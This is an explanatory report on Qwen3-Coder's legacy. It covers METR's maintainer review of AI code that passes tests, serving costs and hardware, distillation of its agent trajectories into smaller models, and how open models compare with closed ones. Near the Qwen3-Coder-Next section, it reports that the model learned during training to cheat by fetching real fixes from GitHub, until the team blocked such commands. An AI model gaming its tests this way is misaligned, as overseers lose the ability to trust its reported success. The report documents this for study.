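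Even a fair test does not show whether a project's maintainers would want the code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. For the main analysis, METR sent them only changes that had passed the automated tests.

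Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average about 24 points lower than on the benchmark, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to fix the bug. The models had no chance to respond to criticism, though human contributors normally do.

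METR and OpenAI partly disagree about how often the tests are too strict. When METR's maintainers looked at failed changes on 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable fix. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it was bound to find more faulty tests. A change that fails an unfair test can also be wrong for other reasons.

METR found that GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality than that of the Anthropic models, even when it passed the tests. METR did not include Sonnet 4 or Qwen3-Coder, but if Qwen3-Coder's code had the same weakness, the model would be further behind Sonnet 4 in practice than on the benchmark.

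## What did the release change for open coding agents?

The best-documented effect of Qwen3-Coder's release was that it helped researchers train smaller models. They ran it on tens of thousands of programming tasks and used transcripts of its work as training data. Some of the smaller models came within a few points of its score. The release also gave developers a strong coding model that they could run themselves or rent from competing companies. Other laboratories beat its record among open models in less than four months, and they did not need Qwen3-Coder to do so.

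### Price and hardware

The Apache 2.0 licence made the weights free, but most users still had to pay someone to run the model. Alibaba's launch prices rose with input length, from $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens to $6 and $60.

Input makes up most of the bill for a coding agent, because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model on every turn. *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), from the cloud company Together AI, gives token counts for 258,134 attempts by Qwen3-Coder at programming tasks. On average, an attempt took 61 calls to the model and used 1.75 million input tokens but only 11,000 output tokens. At Alibaba's lowest launch prices, that would cost about $1.80 without a discount for repeated text.

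Together AI put its own cost at about 50 cents per attempt. It based this on $0.50 per million input tokens, half of Alibaba's lowest launch price, and $0.25 per million for the 90% of input that its system had already processed on an earlier turn. Because the weights are public, any company with the hardware can offer the same model and compete on price.

The hardware needed to run the model is expensive. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so 480 billion parameters take up 960 GB of memory. Nebius split the model across eight graphics processors, each of which had to hold about 120 GB of parameters plus the text it was processing. Eight 80 GB processors would not have enough memory unless each parameter were stored in one byte, which would reduce the total to 480 GB at some risk to quality. The compressed version ran on a 512 GB Mac Studio, so one person could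 run the model at home, but only on a machine with unusually large memory.

### Actual use and the fate of Qwen Code

Usage of Qwen3-Coder-480B is hard to measure. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) covers the whole Qwen family, including models small enough to run on a laptop, so it is weak evidence of demand for a model that needs a whole server.

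Qwen Code has outlasted the model it was released with. On 1 November 2026 it had 28,900 stars on GitHub, according to Star History, and its developers were still updating it dozens of times a week. Stars are bookmarks, so they are better evidence of interest than of regular use.

Qwen Code also became less tied to Alibaba's models. According to Brethof AI's *Qwen Code review*, it works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as local ones, and has grown from a terminal tool into a desktop app and editor plugins. An experimental feature gives the same task to up to five models, each in its own copy of the project, and keeps the winning model's code.

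Qwen's coding agent became more expensive for some people when Qwen ended the free sign-in tier on 15 April 2026. Qwen advised users to move to Alibaba Cloud or to the hosting services OpenRouter and Fireworks. The software is still free, but users need their own hardware or an account with a model provider. By the time of Brethof AI's review, Alibaba's coding plan cost $50 a month, and the company sold only a limited number of places each day.

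### How the model taught smaller ones

A model can learn to act as an agent by imitating the records of a better one. Nebius calls the version it used rejection fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. The team collects real bugs with tests for each fix, in the same form as SWE-bench tasks.
2. The teacher, here Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, tries to repair each bug, often several times. The scaffold saves the full trajectory.
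3. A script runs the tests on the teacher's final code. The team throws out trajectories that fail.
4. The student, a smaller or less specialised model, trains on the rest. At each point in a trajectory, it sees everything that has happened so far and learns to predict what the teacher did next.

The last step uses the same kind of objective as pretraining:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

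The sum runs over the N tokens that the teacher wrote. The loss is small when the student gives those tokens high probabilities, and training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss. Teams commonly exclude command output from the sum, because the student needs to learn to choose commands, not to predict what the computer will print.

Fine-tuning on a teacher model's trajectories is much simpler than reinforcement learning, because the teacher generates them all before training starts. Anyone who downloads the trajectories doesn't need to run the teacher.

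Nebius published 67,074 trajectories generated with Qwen3-Coder from 1,823 Python projects, and 32,161 of them (48%) passed the tests. In an earlier Nebius collection, made with the open models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, 17% succeeded. The tasks and scaffolds differed, but a better teacher model clearly helps, because less computation is wasted on failed trajectories that can't be used for training. Several other public collections had relied on Claude or GPT-4o, which cannot be downloaded.

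Nebius then trained two general-purpose Qwen3 models on the successes. The table shows their results with up to 500 turns per task:

| Test | 30B before | 30B after | 235B before | 235B after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | 25.7% | 50.3% | 46.2% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@5 | 44.2% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| New tasks from September 2025, pass@1 | 14.2% | 28.1% | 25.3% | 34.2% | 35.5% |

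The smaller student model nearly doubled its pass@1 score, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and matched Alibaba's own 30-billion-parameter coding model. Training the student took 65 hours on 16 processors.

The two student models seem to have improved in different ways. The 30B model's pass@5 score rose by as much as its pass@1 score, so it could now solve many tasks it had previously failed in all five attempts. The 235B model could already solve 67.5% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts. Its pass@5 score rose by 6.8 points and its pass@1 score by 15.5, which suggests that much of its gain came from solving tasks more consistently.

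Memorised answers probably do not explain the improvement. Nebius removed every project that appears in SWE-bench Verified from the training data, and both students also improved on the September tasks, which were newer than any of the models. But there were only 49 of those tasks, so the 235B student's near tie with its teacher on them could easily be luck.

### Larger collections and their limits

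Together AI applied the same method on a larger scale in February 2026. It gave Qwen3-Coder 51,201 tasks, with four or eight attempts at each. Of the 258,134 resulting trajectories, 155,144 passed the tests, at a cost of about $130,000, or 84 cents per success. After training on the successes, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one with 4 billion scored 43.0%.

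Together AI took less care than Nebius to keep its training data separate from the benchmark. It removed tasks that had the same problem description or exact starting version of the code as a task in SWE-bench Verified, but this rule still allowed other bugs from the same projects. Almost three quarters of the tasks came from SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs.

The company lists other limits. All the trajectories come from OpenHands with one set of tools, so the students may do worse in other scaffolds. This is a serious concern because the Qwen team found in its experiments that skills learned in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent. Most tasks are bug fixes, which may leave the students weaker at adding features. The user also speaks only once, at the start of each trajectory, whereas real programmers interrupt, correct the agent and change their minds.

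The test filter accepts any code that passes, so a student model also learns from badly written fixes like those METR's maintainers refused to merge.

Some teams used training attempts without checking whether they solved their tasks. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia wanted to use projects whose tests are too difficult to set up, so they told Qwen3-Coder that it could not run code and had to find the bug by reading. They discarded the 35% of attempts in which it tried to run code anyway, along with attempts that changed nothing or misused the tools. This left 300,000 training trajectories. They then added 13,000 trajectories in which Qwen3-Coder could run code, and also did not check whether these had solved their tasks.

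A 32-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.8%. The smaller student came within nine points of the score Alibaba had published for Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 34 times as many parameters.

Training on unfiltered trajectories can also make a model worse. *SWE-OPD* (2026) trained a newer 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on all of a teacher model's trajectories, including the failed ones, and its scores fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points on three benchmarks. The paper suggests that the student had already been trained extensively, and that copying another model's behaviour may have disrupted what it had learned. It predicts that keeping only successful trajectories would recover part of the loss. The teacher was not Qwen3-Coder, but the result suggests that the large gains at Nebius depended partly on starting with students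 that had little skill as agents.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) used the failing attempts from CoderForge as well as the passing ones, training models to tell them apart. A model that does this well could pick which attempt to submit when an agent makes several.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next

Alibaba also used the model as a teacher for Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model it released in early 2026. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, so it needs a sixth as much memory as Qwen3-Coder and less than a tenth as much computation per token.

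According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the larger model produced its successor's practice trajectories in six scaffolds, including OpenHands, Claude Code and Qwen Code. This avoids a limitation of CoderForge, which relies on a single scaffold. The larger model also wrote questions and answers based on web pages and cleaned up the pages by removing advertisements and broken formatting. In a trial, the cleaned text raised the score on EvalPlus, a test of writing short functions, from 54.4% to 63.1%.

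The successor scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified with up to 300 turns, slightly more than the 69.6% Alibaba had reported for its teacher with up to 500. A model trained only to imitate its teacher would not normally surpass it, but the Qwen team also used reinforcement learning on a new collection of about 800,000 tasks from real projects, plus other tasks with artificial bugs. During this stage, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

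The model also learned to cheat by reconnecting its copy of a project to GitHub and downloading the real fix, even though the team had removed the project's later history. The team then blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and a tool for fetching it, and found no more cheating when it read through the trajectories.

Outside tests confirm that the smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, is better at this kind of work. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that, in the same scaffold, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 72.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the 480-billion-parameter model scored 67.6%. Qwen3.6 27B, a general-purpose model, scored 76.2% and needs only 54 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. Within a year of the release, a developer could therefore get better results on one graphics processor than Qwen3-Coder had given on eight.

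### How long the record lasted

By November 2025, Qwen3-Coder's claim to be the best open model on SWE-bench Verified no longer held. That month, Moonshot reported 71.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was 1.7 points higher than Qwen3-Coder's score, a difference of eight or nine tasks. The test conditions differed, because Kimi K2 Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, which Qwen3-Coder does not do, and Moonshot used its own scaffold.

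Better evidence came a few months later from a comparison of scaffolds by Alibaba's Qwen team. With their best scaffolds, DeepSeek-V3.2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 (73.2%) and MiniMax's M2.1 (74.8%) all beat Qwen3-Coder's record of 69.6%. Alibaba had little reason to flatter these Chinese competitors, and it limited them to 300 turns, fewer than Qwen3-Coder was allowed when it set that record.

By April 2026 the best open-weight score was about 80%. Ludwig and colleagues list MiniMax-M2.5 at 80.2% and Qwen3-Coder at 69.6%, and describe both as OpenHands results. Their figures for the two Qwen models are identical to Alibaba's, so they may have copied published scores, in which case MiniMax may have used a different scaffold. They also list scores from a set-up of their own design in which the models could not run code. MiniMax-M2.5 got 69.5% there and Qwen3-Coder 59.4%, so the ten-point gap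 is probably real.

Qwen3-Coder deserves very little credit for this progress. Kimi K2 came out before it and GLM-4.5 came out the same month, so neither could have drawn much on it. Moonshot and Zhipu already had strong models to build on. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes both July 2025 releases in a timeline of key open-weight models but leaves out Qwen3-Coder. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) dates the breakout of open models to the summer of 2026, when GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow.

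The training collections are a more direct result of the release, since they consist of trajectories generated by Qwen3-Coder. But other models were also available as teachers. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) used successful Kimi K2 trajectories in the same way, and Together AI's survey of public collections includes some made with GLM and DeepSeek models, though the two largest were made with Qwen3-Coder. Without Qwen3-Coder, similar collections would probably have appeared, perhaps later or with fewer successful trajectories.

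### Open models in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points on an index that combines many tests, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available closed model.

Raschka converts such gaps into time by finding the first day on which a public closed model matched the open model's score. Moonshot released the Kimi weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached 337 points. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The same method gives a lag at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures do not show open models steadily closing the gap, although the models have improved greatly since 2024.

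Other measures put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, with the best closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. It also cites Epoch AI's average of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in cybersecurity. All these estimates cover only publicly available models, and companies may have had better ones in private for some time.

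Alibaba no longer offers its strongest model for download. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter model with closed weights on 16 November 2026. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Its output price is below Qwen3-Coder's lowest output price at launch.

Alibaba again compared its model with Anthropic's, claiming better coding results for Qwen4-Max than for Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its own charts show mixed results. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the DeepSWE coding test, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Alibaba still offers open weights for smaller models such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests*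 (2026) reports that the company promised smaller Qwen4 models soon.
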